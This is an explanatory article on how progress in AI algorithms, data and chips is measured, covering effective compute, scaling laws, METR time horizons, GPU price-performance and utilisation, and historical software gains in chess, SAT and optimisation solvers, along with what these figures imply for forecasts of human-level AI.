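# Measuring progress in AI software and hardware, and what periods without breakthroughs say about when human-level AI will arrive

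## What software progress and hardware progress mean

An AI model improves when its developers spend more computation on training it, or when they find ways to get more out of the same computation. People who forecast when human-level AI will arrive try to track both. Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Hardware progress is improvement in chips, usually measured by price-performance, the computing speed that one inflation-adjusted dollar of hardware buys. Software progress is improvement in the algorithms that train a model and the data it learns from. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey that over 100 experts helped produce, lists compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs behind recent advances.

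### Compute, training and capability

AI computation is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. For a language model, training compute is roughly 6ND, an approximation used in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). N is the number of parameters (the values set during training), and D is the number of tokens (the fragments of words into which developers split the training text). A model with ten billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10²² FLOP. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues.

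The first stage of training, called pretraining, usually takes the most compute. In this stage, the model learns general patterns from enormous quantities of text, images or sound. The later stages, called post-training, shape its behaviour and reasoning. For example, developers might train the model further on chosen examples or reward it for correct answers to mathematics problems. The distinction matters for measurement because developers publish very little about how much compute post-training takes.

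To compare models, researchers use benchmarks, fixed sets of test questions or tasks. They also use the model's error at predicting text, which has the advantage of changing smoothly as models grow. A scaling law is a fitted formula that links this error to the size of the model, its data and its training compute. The version that Ho and colleagues start from is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error, E is the part of it that no model could remove, and A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from trained models. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the dataset grows, but both shrink slowly. If α were 0.3, halving the second term would take a model ten times as large. This is why people in the field talk about compute in multiples and draw it on logarithmic scales. An extra 10²² FLOP means a great deal to a small model and almost nothing to a large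 one.

A newer measure of capability is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a running record on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. For most of its tasks, METR pays professionals to do the work and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish two-hour tasks in minutes. A model also doesn't reliably complete every task shorter than its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded on a third and always failed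 on another third.

The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are tidier than most paid work, so even a very long time horizon would not show that AI had reached human level. The test is also running out of hard tasks, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) cites the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. That estimate is about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

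### Software progress as a shift of a curve

A graph of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, can show software progress. With the software held fixed, for example at the algorithms and data of 2022, models trained with more compute do better, so the curve rises. Better software reaches each level of capability with less compute, which moves the curve to the left. In its newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, uses this shift to define software progress. The size of the shift is the efficiency gain, which is the factor by which the newer software reduces the training compute needed for the same result.

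Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain since a chosen baseline. Suppose the old software needs 10²⁴ FLOP to score 60 on some benchmark, and the new software needs a quarter of that. The efficiency gain is 4. If a developer then trains a model with the new software and 10²⁵ FLOP, the run has 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, 40 times that of the old run. Anyone who uses this figure assumes that the old software would have produced a model about as good with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nobody carried out that run, and at large scales hardly anyone can afford to check.

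A real case comes close to these numbers. In 2012, AlexNet set off a wave of interest in neural networks by how well it classified photographs. OpenAI found that GoogLeNet, another image classifier, reached the same accuracy two years later with 4.3 times less training compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), who made that comparison, also calculated effective compute in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold and efficiency improved 25-fold, so effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. OpenAI likens this adjustment to correcting dollars for inflation, because a FLOP in 2019 could accomplish more than a FLOP in 2012.

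Ho and colleagues split the adjustment into two parts, because better software can make a model perform as though it had more parameters or as though it had been trained on more text. If new methods make each parameter worth two old ones and each token worth three, effective compute rises sixfold, since it is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens.

Treating the efficiency gain as a single number is correct only if the old and new curves are parallel. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead write the gain as a function of compute, f(C). The new algorithm with C/f(C) FLOP performs as well as the old one with C FLOP. If f(C) grows with C, the change in algorithm is a scale-dependent innovation.

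A hypothetical example shows how much this can matter. Two algorithms perform equally at 10²⁰ FLOP, but the new one's curve is twice as steep, so ten times more compute helps it as much as a hundred times more helps the old one. The new algorithm needs 10²¹ FLOP to match the old one at 10²² FLOP, a gain of 10, and 10²² FLOP to match it at 10²⁴ FLOP, a gain of 100. The gain is larger in the second comparison only because the compute budget is larger, since the algorithms are the same in both.

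The example also shows that there are two ways to measure how much compute a new algorithm saves. At a budget of 10²² FLOP, the new algorithm could match the old one's performance with 10 times less compute, while the old algorithm would need 100 times more compute to match the new one's performance. Anson Ho noted in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) that people often confuse these two quantities and that there is little experimental evidence on how much they differ.

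Distillation, training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, also complicates the definition of software progress. Researchers usually count only the small model's training compute and not the large model's, which makes the small model look very efficient. By that count, distillation does reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. But Epoch AI points out that if the largest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can pass its abilities to models trained with less compute but doesn't help anyone train a better model with the same 10²⁵ FLOP. This kind of software progress affects how fast others catch up, but adds much less to what the leading developers can build.

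Many papers call the whole leftward shift "algorithmic progress". It is clearer to use that phrase only for the part that comes from better algorithms, because Epoch AI thinks much of the shift, perhaps most of it, comes from better data.

### Why software progress is harder to observe

Hardware can be measured by how many operations a chip performs per second and how many dollars it costs. Rated speeds and list prices can both mislead, but people comparing chips at least agree on what they are measuring. Software progress has no such unit. Researchers see it only through what trained models can do, and must then work out how much of the result the compute would have produced without better software. In 2020, Hernandez and Brown described hardware trends as "relatively quantifiable" and algorithmic progress as harder to measure, and Gundlach and colleagues still drew the same contrast five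 years later.

Progress is easier to measure for some software, such as programs that sort lists. The size of the problem is the length of the list, a correct answer is easy to recognise, and computer scientists can count operations. For a list of a million items, a method whose work grows with the square of the length needs about 10¹² steps, while quicksort, a standard method, needs on average about 20 million, a 50,000-fold improvement that leaves little to dispute. Nobody has a comparable count for how difficult it is to summarise a contract or recognise a dog.

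Benchmark scores measure software progress poorly. Hernandez and Brown compare two improvements in accuracy, from 89% to 94% and from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both add five points, but the first cuts errors by a little under half and the second cuts them 500-fold. Different tests use different units, and most papers report a better result without separating the effect of a better method from that of a larger training run. Benchmarks also become less useful over time, because a test can't measure further progress once every new model gets nearly everything right. Models took 15 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, seven years on the photographs of ImageNet, and nine months on a set of language tasks called GLUE.

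Combining many benchmarks into one index helps when individual benchmarks wear out, but the index still doesn't measure a physical quantity. A September 2026 entry on Epoch AI's page *AI software progress* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as leading the Epoch Capabilities Index with a score of 166. That score ranks the model against others, whereas 10²⁶ FLOP is an amount of computation.

Fixing a level of performance and measuring the compute needed to reach it, as in the AlexNet comparison, partly avoids this problem because the result is in FLOP. But the result depends heavily on the level chosen. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* reports that in image recognition, the estimated time for the required compute to halve can differ by a factor of ten depending on which accuracy the researcher picks.

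The dollar cost of training does not isolate software progress either, because it also falls with cheaper chips, cheaper cloud services and better use of each chip's capacity. In a public contest to train an image classifier cheaply to a set accuracy, entrants cut the cost 184-fold, from $2,323 to $12.60. Hernandez and Brown had found only a tenfold fall in the FLOP needed for that same accuracy.

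The contrast with hardware has limits, because developers keep the training compute of many commercial models secret and outsiders have to estimate it. Still, a company could disclose its FLOP count, whereas no disclosure would produce a single agreed number for the quality of its software.

### The two questions

Early forecasts often used hardware alone. The writer Vernor Vinge based a 1993 prediction on hardware trends, then conceded in a 2003 reprint that enough hardware might arrive before the software problem was solved. A 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) describes Vinge's prediction and concession, and cites the economist Robin Hanson's reminder that "AI takes software, not just hardware." The essay then discusses whether forecasters could extrapolate software progress instead. The notes for *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, an online discussion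 of forecasting, also consider this approach because software looks like the bottleneck.

Forecasters care about the answer because the two rates multiply. Say that human-level AI will need R times the effective compute of today's largest run, that training compute grows by a factor h each year through better chips and bigger budgets, and that software makes each FLOP worth s times more each year. The wait in years is

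log R / (log h + log s)

If, for illustration, R is a million and h is 4, the wait is 6.6 years when s is 2 and 3.7 years when s is 10. Errors in h also change the result. With s at 10, lowering h from 4 to 2 lengthens the wait to 4.6 years. Epoch AI reports that the error bars on published estimates of s run from about 1.1 to 300, which, with h at 4, puts the wait anywhere from 9.3 years down to 1.9. R is also a guess, and often a worse one, but even a forecaster who knew R would need a good estimate of s. So the first question is how well anyone can measure software progress, and how far those measurements deserve the trust that people give to hardware figures.

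The second question is what a forecaster should conclude at the end of a quiet period, meaning a span of years in which observers at the time saw no major advance towards human-level AI. The forecaster might need to revise the hazard rate, which is the probability that human-level AI arrives in the next year, given that it has not arrived yet. If the forecaster already expected long gaps between advances, the rate might need to change very little. Some past periods were quiet in this sense, but 2026 is not. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at nearly twice their pace of March 2024 to October 2025.

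Gundlach and colleagues ask whether algorithmic progress has come from many small improvements along a smooth trend or from a few large ones with long gaps between them. The answer bears on both questions. Several flat years would be a surprise, and a reason to revise the forecast, if the trend is smooth, but they are ordinary if most progress comes from a few large advances. Scale-dependent innovations complicate this, because the efficiency gain from an old idea can keep growing while developers merely enlarge their training runs. A period with no new ideas may then be measured as one of fast software progress.

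## How hardware progress is measured, and how well

The best-known hardware trend is the growth in the number of transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a square inch of chip had been doubling every year. People now usually state this trend, Moore's law, as a doubling every 18 to 24 months. Transistors are easy to count, but the count doesn't measure speed. Until about 2004, engineers could pack in more transistors without the chip drawing more power, a regularity known as Dennard scaling. Then heat stopped clock speeds from rising, and chipmakers put several processors on each chip instead, according to Coyle and Hampton's *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023). Nordhaus found in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) that computer performance outpaced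 Moore's law by 18% a year from 1982 to 2001. In Coyle and Hampton's data, which start in 1998, ordinary processors fell short of Moore's law in every period.

### Operations per second since 1850

Nordhaus, an economist, measured speed directly, in standard operations per second. On his scale, a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of one.

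No single test suits both an adding machine and a modern PC, so Nordhaus linked several. For machines before the mid-1940s, he mostly compared the time they took to add. One source was a 1909 report by the manufacturer Burroughs, in which a clerk with an adding machine worked six times as fast as a clerk without one. For later computers, he used formulas that combine arithmetic speed with memory, and then standard sets of test programs. Errors can accumulate when tests are linked this way, so a colleague timed a Dell PC on a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The PC was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by those timings, compared with 410 billion on the linked index. The early data are weaker, and estimates for one machine can differ threefold.

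Nordhaus estimates the total gain since manual computing at between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times, depending on the measure. Much of this 45-fold gap exists because the measures track different things. He estimates a gain of about 2 trillion times in raw speed and 73 trillion times in how much computing an hour's wages buy. The wage figure is higher partly because wages rose much faster than prices.

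The 45-fold disagreement is small when spread over the whole period. A quantity that grows at a continuous rate g for T years multiplies by e^(gT), so the disagreement changes g by (ln 45)/T. From 1850 to 2006, that is 3.8/156, or 2.4 percentage points a year. Compounded annually, Nordhaus's main measures give growth of 20% to 23% a year. The long span makes the agreement look better than it is, because progress ran at about 3% a year before the 1940s and nearly all the gain came later. Even if the whole disagreement had arisen after 1945, it would amount to about 6 percentage points a year.

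Even an accurate average of past growth can be a poor forecast of future growth. Nordhaus estimates that the computing a dollar bought grew by about 24% a year in the decade after 1975 and about 110% a year in the decade after that.

Nordhaus's series also conflicts with official statistics. It implies that a dollar bought 78% more computing each year from 1990 to 2002, while US government price indexes for computers over roughly the same years imply 19% to 37%. One reason is that the official indexes cover whole computers, and much of the hardware in them does no computing. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell computer contained a $218 Intel processor. The official index for semiconductors alone implies 66% a year, much closer to Nordhaus's figure.

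### Epoch AI's series for AI chips

AI developers train models on graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips that do many calculations at once, so a series for ordinary computers is a poor guide to their costs. Epoch AI instead combines sales and price data for 24 AI chips, from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. For each quarter it calculates

price-performance = Σ (performance × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

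where the sums run over all the chips. This is an average weighted by spending, so a chip that few people buy hardly affects it. Performance is the chip's peak number of operations per second times the number of bits (zeros and ones) in each number it works on. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore scores the same.

Between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, the computing power a dollar buys rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second, adjusted for inflation. The fitted trend is growth of 49% a year, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still listed the same figure in November.

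Price-performance grew at 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation. The value for money of individual chips changed little. The H100, from the previous generation, became about 25% better value over three years through lower prices and inflation. The GB200, a Blackwell chip, offered nearly twice the H100's performance per dollar from the start, and its successor, the GB300, offered even more. By the end of 2025, the GB300 accounted for just over half of spending. The interval of 36% to 66% comes from resampling 12 quarterly figures that cover only one change of generation, so it can't show whether the next generation will bring a similar jump.

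Epoch AI also compares the GB300 with the P100, which Nvidia launched in 2016. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in constant dollars and has roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar rose about 37-fold, or 47% a year over a little more than nine years. This is close to the 49% trend, though the comparison covers a much longer period.

### Why earlier estimates were lower

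Epoch AI's previous estimates of how fast performance per dollar improves ran from 30% to 39% a year. The first, in 2022, covered 470 GPUs, many of them ordinary graphics cards. *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) covered only chips that researchers had used for AI. Rahman (2024), in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*, used leading data-centre hardware and, as Epoch AI explains, calculated the price per GPU by dividing the price of an eight-GPU server by eight.

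| Estimate | Chips | Price used | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021, in 32-bit arithmetic | Chip | 33% (29% to 36%) |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 33 AI chips, in 32-bit arithmetic | Chip, or cloud rental less an assumed profit | 39% (27% to 54%) |
| Rahman, 2024 | Leading data-centre GPUs | One-eighth of a server | 30% |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 AI chips, 2023–2025, in bit-operations | Chip, weighted by spending | 49% (36% to 66%) |

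The measured rate of progress depends on which chips and which period are chosen. In the 2022 data, the 26 GPUs common in AI research improved by 40% a year, while the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month improved by 27%. Coyle and Hampton reanalysed the same 470 GPUs, let the trend change in 2015, and found growth of 39% a year before then and 21% after. (They report rates as base-10 logarithms, so the "8% per year" in their text means 21%.) Ordinary processors gained only about 3% a year after 2015, and their price-performance grew by 12% a year or shrank by 13%, depending on the test.

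Older estimates for GPUs vary more, from 17% to 59% a year. Epoch AI found errors in the data behind the highest figure and suspects that another estimate was based on only nine data points. Agreement between studies can also mislead, because many reuse the same numbers. For example, AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compared four long-run series, two of which used data collected by the roboticist Hans Moravec.

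### Peak speed and achieved speed

All the AI-chip estimates in the table use the peak speed on the manufacturer's specification sheet, which no training run reaches. FLOP utilisation is the share of that peak that a run turns into useful arithmetic. Engineers calculate it by multiplying the FLOP needed per token, about six times the number of parameters, by the tokens each chip processes per second, then dividing by the chip's peak. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes the training of Apertus, a Swiss language model with 70 billion parameters. Each GPU processed about 723 tokens per second, or about 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. The Alps supercomputer uses Nvidia's GH200, which has a 16-bit peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so utilisation was about 31%.

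Other utilisation figures vary widely. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reports up to 54% on H100s. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for a model trained on newer B300 chips, or 18% if the slow periods after restarts are included. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2026) reports an average of about 20% across a group of the company's own clusters, where engineers consider 35% to 50% healthy. Utilisation is also easy to miscalculate. For one job on 288 GPUs, the software reported 54% because it had miscounted the model's arithmetic, while counters inside the chips showed 26%.

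Much of the shortfall comes from moving data. A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them, and its arithmetic units sit idle until the numbers arrive. Epoch AI's 2023 study found that memory capacity and bandwidth (the amount of data that memory can transfer per second) doubled about every four years, while computing speed doubled every 2.3 years. Large runs must also pass data between thousands of chips. *Democratizing AI* (2025) describes training software that sustained about 40% of the advertised peak on up to 4,096 processors of the US supercomputer Frontier, but only 22% on 32,768.

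Low utilisation would distort the growth rate only if utilisation changed over time, since halving every figure in a series leaves the trend unchanged. If utilisation fell from 40% to 20% over three years, growth of 49% a year in peak price-performance would correspond to 18% a year in achieved price-performance. If the same fall took ten years, achieved price-performance would still grow by 39% a year.

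Software can also raise the utilisation of existing chips. Patel and Nishball tracked the training of a model the size of GPT-3 on 128 H100s during 2024. Utilisation rose from 34% to 54% as NVIDIA's engineers improved the software that runs on the chips and passes data between them. The same hardware did 57% more work, which is more than a typical year's improvement in price-performance. New chips seem to start well below their potential and improve for a year or two, so the result of comparing one with a mature chip depends on the timing.

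Peak speed can understate progress too. In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Its measure for agents accounts for memory and communication between chips.

### Narrower number formats

A number format sets how many bits a chip uses for each number. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but it also takes less memory and smaller circuits, so a chip can do more operations per second. AI training tolerates low precision surprisingly well, and developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit, then 8-bit, and recently 4-bit. Chipmakers have added tensor cores, which are circuits that multiply whole blocks of such numbers at once. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, chips with tensor cores ran on average about eight times faster in 16-bit arithmetic than in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

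Comparisons between chips depend heavily on the number format. In 32-bit arithmetic, the processor in the GB300 is only about eight times as fast as the P100, according to a chip table from Epoch AI. In 16-bit arithmetic, it is 120 to 130 times as fast. Since it has 5.5 times the price, performance per dollar improved by under 5% a year in 32-bit arithmetic and about 40% a year in 16-bit, against 47% in bit-operations. Developers now do most of their AI training in shorter formats, so the 32-bit figure is a poor measure of progress in AI hardware. A forecaster who used it would conclude that hardware had nearly stopped improving.

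In Hot Chips' *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA broke down a thousandfold gain over ten years in how fast a single chip can run models. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 16, more complex instructions 12.5, and better manufacturing only 2.5. The gain from formats can't continue for long, because 4-bit numbers can be halved only twice before they reach 1 bit.

The gain from using shorter number formats also depends on software. Rounding errors can ruin a training run, so researchers must work out which calculations can use short numbers and adjust the training method. In June 2025, NVIDIA reported that GB200 systems trained a large Llama model 2.2 times as fast as the previous generation. Later, with 4-bit training, new training recipes and better software, it reported a speed-up of as much as 3.2 times on the same benchmark. A forecaster could reasonably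 credit that extra gain to hardware or to software, as long as it isn't counted twice.

### Prices that nobody lists

Most AI chips have no list price, so Epoch AI estimates prices from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. It usually uses a single price for each type of chip, such as $26,000 for the H100 in 2025. Patel and Nishball estimate that a large cloud company pays about $190,000 for a server with eight H100s, which is less than $24,000 per chip, including the rest of the server.

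Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centres. Epoch AI prices these chips at what the companies pay their manufacturing partners, while Nvidia's prices include a large profit. On these figures, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, partly because of Nvidia's margin. The effect on the average is limited because Nvidia took most of the spending, but the series would rise if Nvidia cut its margins, even if the chips stayed the same.

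Chip prices also exclude the cost of the rest of the system. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a chart built on Epoch AI's data, leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure. Patel and Nishball estimate that a GB200 costs 1.6 times as much to own and run as an H100 when these are included. Its peak speed is about 2.5 times as high, so it offers roughly 1.6 times the performance per dollar, compared with 1.8 times in Epoch AI's chip-only figures.

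### How much the errors matter

Data on complete machines give a rough check on the estimates for AI chips. Epoch AI found that from 2019 to 2025 the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware costs doubled every year, which implies 25% more performance per dollar each year. This is within the range of most of those estimates, from Coyle and Hampton's 21% after 2015 to Epoch AI's 49% since 2023.

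That range matters over a decade, because price-performance grows about 7-fold at 21% a year and 54-fold at 49%. It has less effect on a forecast of human-level AI. In the earlier example with a 6.6-year wait, training compute grew fourfold a year. If that growth included hardware gains of 21% a year and the true figure were 49%, the wait would fall to 6.0 years. The published range for software changed the wait far more.

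## Contests and records in chess, logic and optimisation

Software progress is easiest to measure when a task stays the same for decades and the old programs still run. The rules of chess haven't changed since people first programmed computers to play it, and a logic problem from 1994 is as hard now as it was then. Researchers can run an old program and a new one on the same task and the same computer, so any difference in the results comes from the software.

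### Six fields up to 2013

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Grace collected such records for MIRI and concluded that software gains had been 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains. She called the work a set of first glances, and AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats the figure "with low confidence".

Grace's most detailed data come from contests between SAT solvers. These programs look for a way to set the variables in a long logical formula to true or false so that the whole formula comes out true. She sums up their gain as 5% to 15% a year, although her tables for the contests of 2007, 2009 and 2011 show the time per problem falling by 12% to 29% a year. On problems from industry and problems written by hand, times fell by 13% a year between the first two contests but by 36% a year between the last two.

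In the Elo system used to rate chess programs, a player rated 100 points above an opponent can expect to score about 64%. The best programs gained about 50 Elo a year over four decades, and Grace attributes roughly half of that to hardware, based on very noisy estimates. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes the record as close to a straight line, apart from a jump in 2008 equal to four years of ordinary progress. That year, some programs on the rating list began running on faster computers just as a much stronger program, Rybka 3, took the lead, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the jump.

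Players of the board game Go measure strength in stones, the head start a weaker player needs for an even game. Go programs gained about one stone a year for three decades, again with hardware contributing about half. In factoring, or splitting a large number into primes, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year and reached 222 digits. But the computing time behind the records had risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much software had contributed. Her figures for physics simulation show software and hardware contributing about equally, but they come from a report that argued for more support for this work, so they probably feature fast-improving examples.

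Integer programming is the search for the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries on each route. Grace found that solvers for these problems had roughly doubled in speed every year. In machine learning, she found that gains in percentage accuracy shrank steeply over time. Programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, for example, got about 90% right in 1992 and 93% in 2008.

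The overall figure of 50% to 100% fits chess, Go and the physics simulations, but it can't fit both SAT solvers, which improved by 5% to 15% a year, and integer programming, which improved by 100% a year. For factoring and machine learning, Grace had no breakdown of progress into hardware and software.

### Swapping programs and machines

Historical records mix software progress with hardware progress, because each year's best program usually ran on that year's computers. The cleanest way to separate them is to run old software on new machines and new software on old machines. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider did this in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), using a PC from 1999 and a server from 2019. On each machine they ran three SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

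| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software on the old machine beat old software on the new machine by 94 to 80. The two teams tie at 124 if each gets credit for every problem that at least one of its solvers finished. Solvers differed greatly in how much they gained from 20 years of hardware. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one, while siege, from 2003, went from 37 to 93.

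Newer hardware alone raised the average number of problems solved by 27, newer software alone raised it by 41, and the two together raised it by 138. About half of the gain therefore required both, and there is no correct way to divide that half between hardware and software. Some of it may reflect how many problems happened to be just easy enough to solve with both improvements, but Fichte and colleagues also suspect that developers tune their solvers to modern hardware. MapleSat19, which won a 2019 contest, solved the most problems of any solver on the new machine but the fewest of the three new solvers on the old one.

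Paul Christiano raised the same difficulty for chess in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He offered a prize for an experiment that would measure the efficiency gain both ways, by giving a new program less compute and an old one more.

IBM used a supercomputer to beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) ran modern chess programs with very little compute. He estimates that Stockfish 8, a much later program, could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC.

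Hippke's follow-up, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), tested old programs with more compute. Stockfish 3 (2013) needed about 32 times more compute to match Stockfish 13 (2021). Stockfish 13 matched Stockfish 3 with roughly 30 times less compute, though this figure comes from only ten games. The two ways of measuring an efficiency gain can differ widely in principle, but they nearly agreed here.

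Hippke also tested a longer span with Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 PC, and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on a modern one. With about 200 times more compute per move, Rebel gained only 274 of the 1,215 points between them, so the remaining 77% is attributed to software.

For the eight years between the two Stockfish versions, Hippke puts software's share of the improvement at 50% to 70%. The 50% figure looks too low, because it rests on a 379-point gap from a rating list that compares programs on equal hardware. The 189 points that Stockfish 3 gained from faster chips should be added to that gap, which makes software's share about two-thirds. Hippke expects the share to be larger over longer periods, because each doubling of compute adds fewer points than the one before.

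Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from historical records. They fitted a line to the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in ratings, which left 12% for everything else, including better algorithms. But software and hardware improved together over that period, so the fit probably overstates the effect of computing power by including some of the gains from software. It implies that Rebel should have gained about 560 points from 200 times more compute, twice its actual gain. Rebel's developer wasn't designing for such fast machines, so the test may understate what hardware can do, but rerunning a program is still better evidence than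 a correlation between two rising trends.

### When the old program never finishes

Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, studied integer programming and linear programming, a related but easier kind of problem in which quantities can be fractions. They ran solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the same modern computer and took the fastest result from each generation. The new software was about nine times faster in linear programming and 50 times faster in integer programming, where the gain averaged 22% a year. To measure the hardware gain, they ran the same old code on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on the modern machine, which was about 20 times faster. On a logarithmic scale, the software gain was about 73% as large as the hardware gain in linear programming and 131% as large in integer programming.

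These averages cover only the problems that both generations could solve. Of 240 integer problems in a standard library, the old solvers failed to finish 149 within 24 hours, even on the modern computer. The new solvers took 104 seconds on average. Nobody knows how long the old ones would have needed, so any speed-up that includes these problems depends on an arbitrary choice of how much time to count for each failure. With a one-hour limit, and each failure counted as one hour, Koch and colleagues get a 37-fold speed-up. With a 24-hour limit they get 335, and if each failure counts as a hundred times that limit, they get 8,125. They report the 50-fold speed-up and the 149 newly solvable problems separately.

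Unfinished runs probably also explain a large disagreement about earlier years. Grace's estimate of a doubling every year rests largely on versions of the solver CPLEX from 1991 to 2007, and implies a gain of about 65,000-fold over that period. Koch and colleagues cite a direct comparison of the 1991 and 2007 versions that found an average speed-up of only 68-fold. The 1991 version solved just 15% of the problems within the time limit, so the comparison doesn't capture most of its slowness. Combining the gains from each version to the next avoids much of this problem and gives far larger totals. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites one such estimate of 780,000-fold for 1991 to 2015.

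With a day of computing time instead of two hours, 12 times as much, the old solvers solved only 14 more problems. This is a difficulty for the idea of effective compute, because on many of the 149 problems the old solvers might not match the new ones with any realistic amount of compute.

Progress has continued since 2020, when none of the leading solvers used GPUs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that GPU use is growing, and estimates the combined gain from hardware and software since the early 2000s at between a thousandfold and a millionfold.

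### Which fields people measure

Grace warned that fields attract attention when their software improves quickly, and her own sources support this. One researcher compiled SAT results to illustrate fast progress, including a problem whose solution time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996, a far larger improvement than any in the contests. Hernandez and Brown point out that the chief executive of Gurobi, a company that sells solvers, produced a linear programming benchmark that showed rapid gains.

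Sherry and Thompson (2021), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, reduced this bias by taking problems from 57 textbooks, whether or not anyone had made progress on them. They traced 113 families of algorithms, each made up of the known methods for one problem, and calculated how much the worst-case number of steps had fallen. About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year, typically because a new method removed exponential growth in the number of steps.

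The typical gain also depended on the size of the problem. The median family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand items, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. At a million items, 30% of families outpaced hardware. Grace's fields therefore look faster than most, though a family can also stop improving because no further improvement is possible. For example, the earliest method for finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum took work that grew with the cube of the list's length. Between 1977 and 1982, researchers reduced this to work that grows in proportion to the length, which is the best possible rate.

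Progress within a family came in rare, large steps, whereas Grace found fairly smooth curves on the scale of years. These findings are compatible because a solver combines many techniques and a benchmark averages its results over hundreds of problems, so a large gain on one problem barely changes the average. Selection may also explain the smoothness. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that people study chess precisely because it improved slowly and steadily. If one breakthrough had settled the game in 1975, there would be no forty-year record to study.

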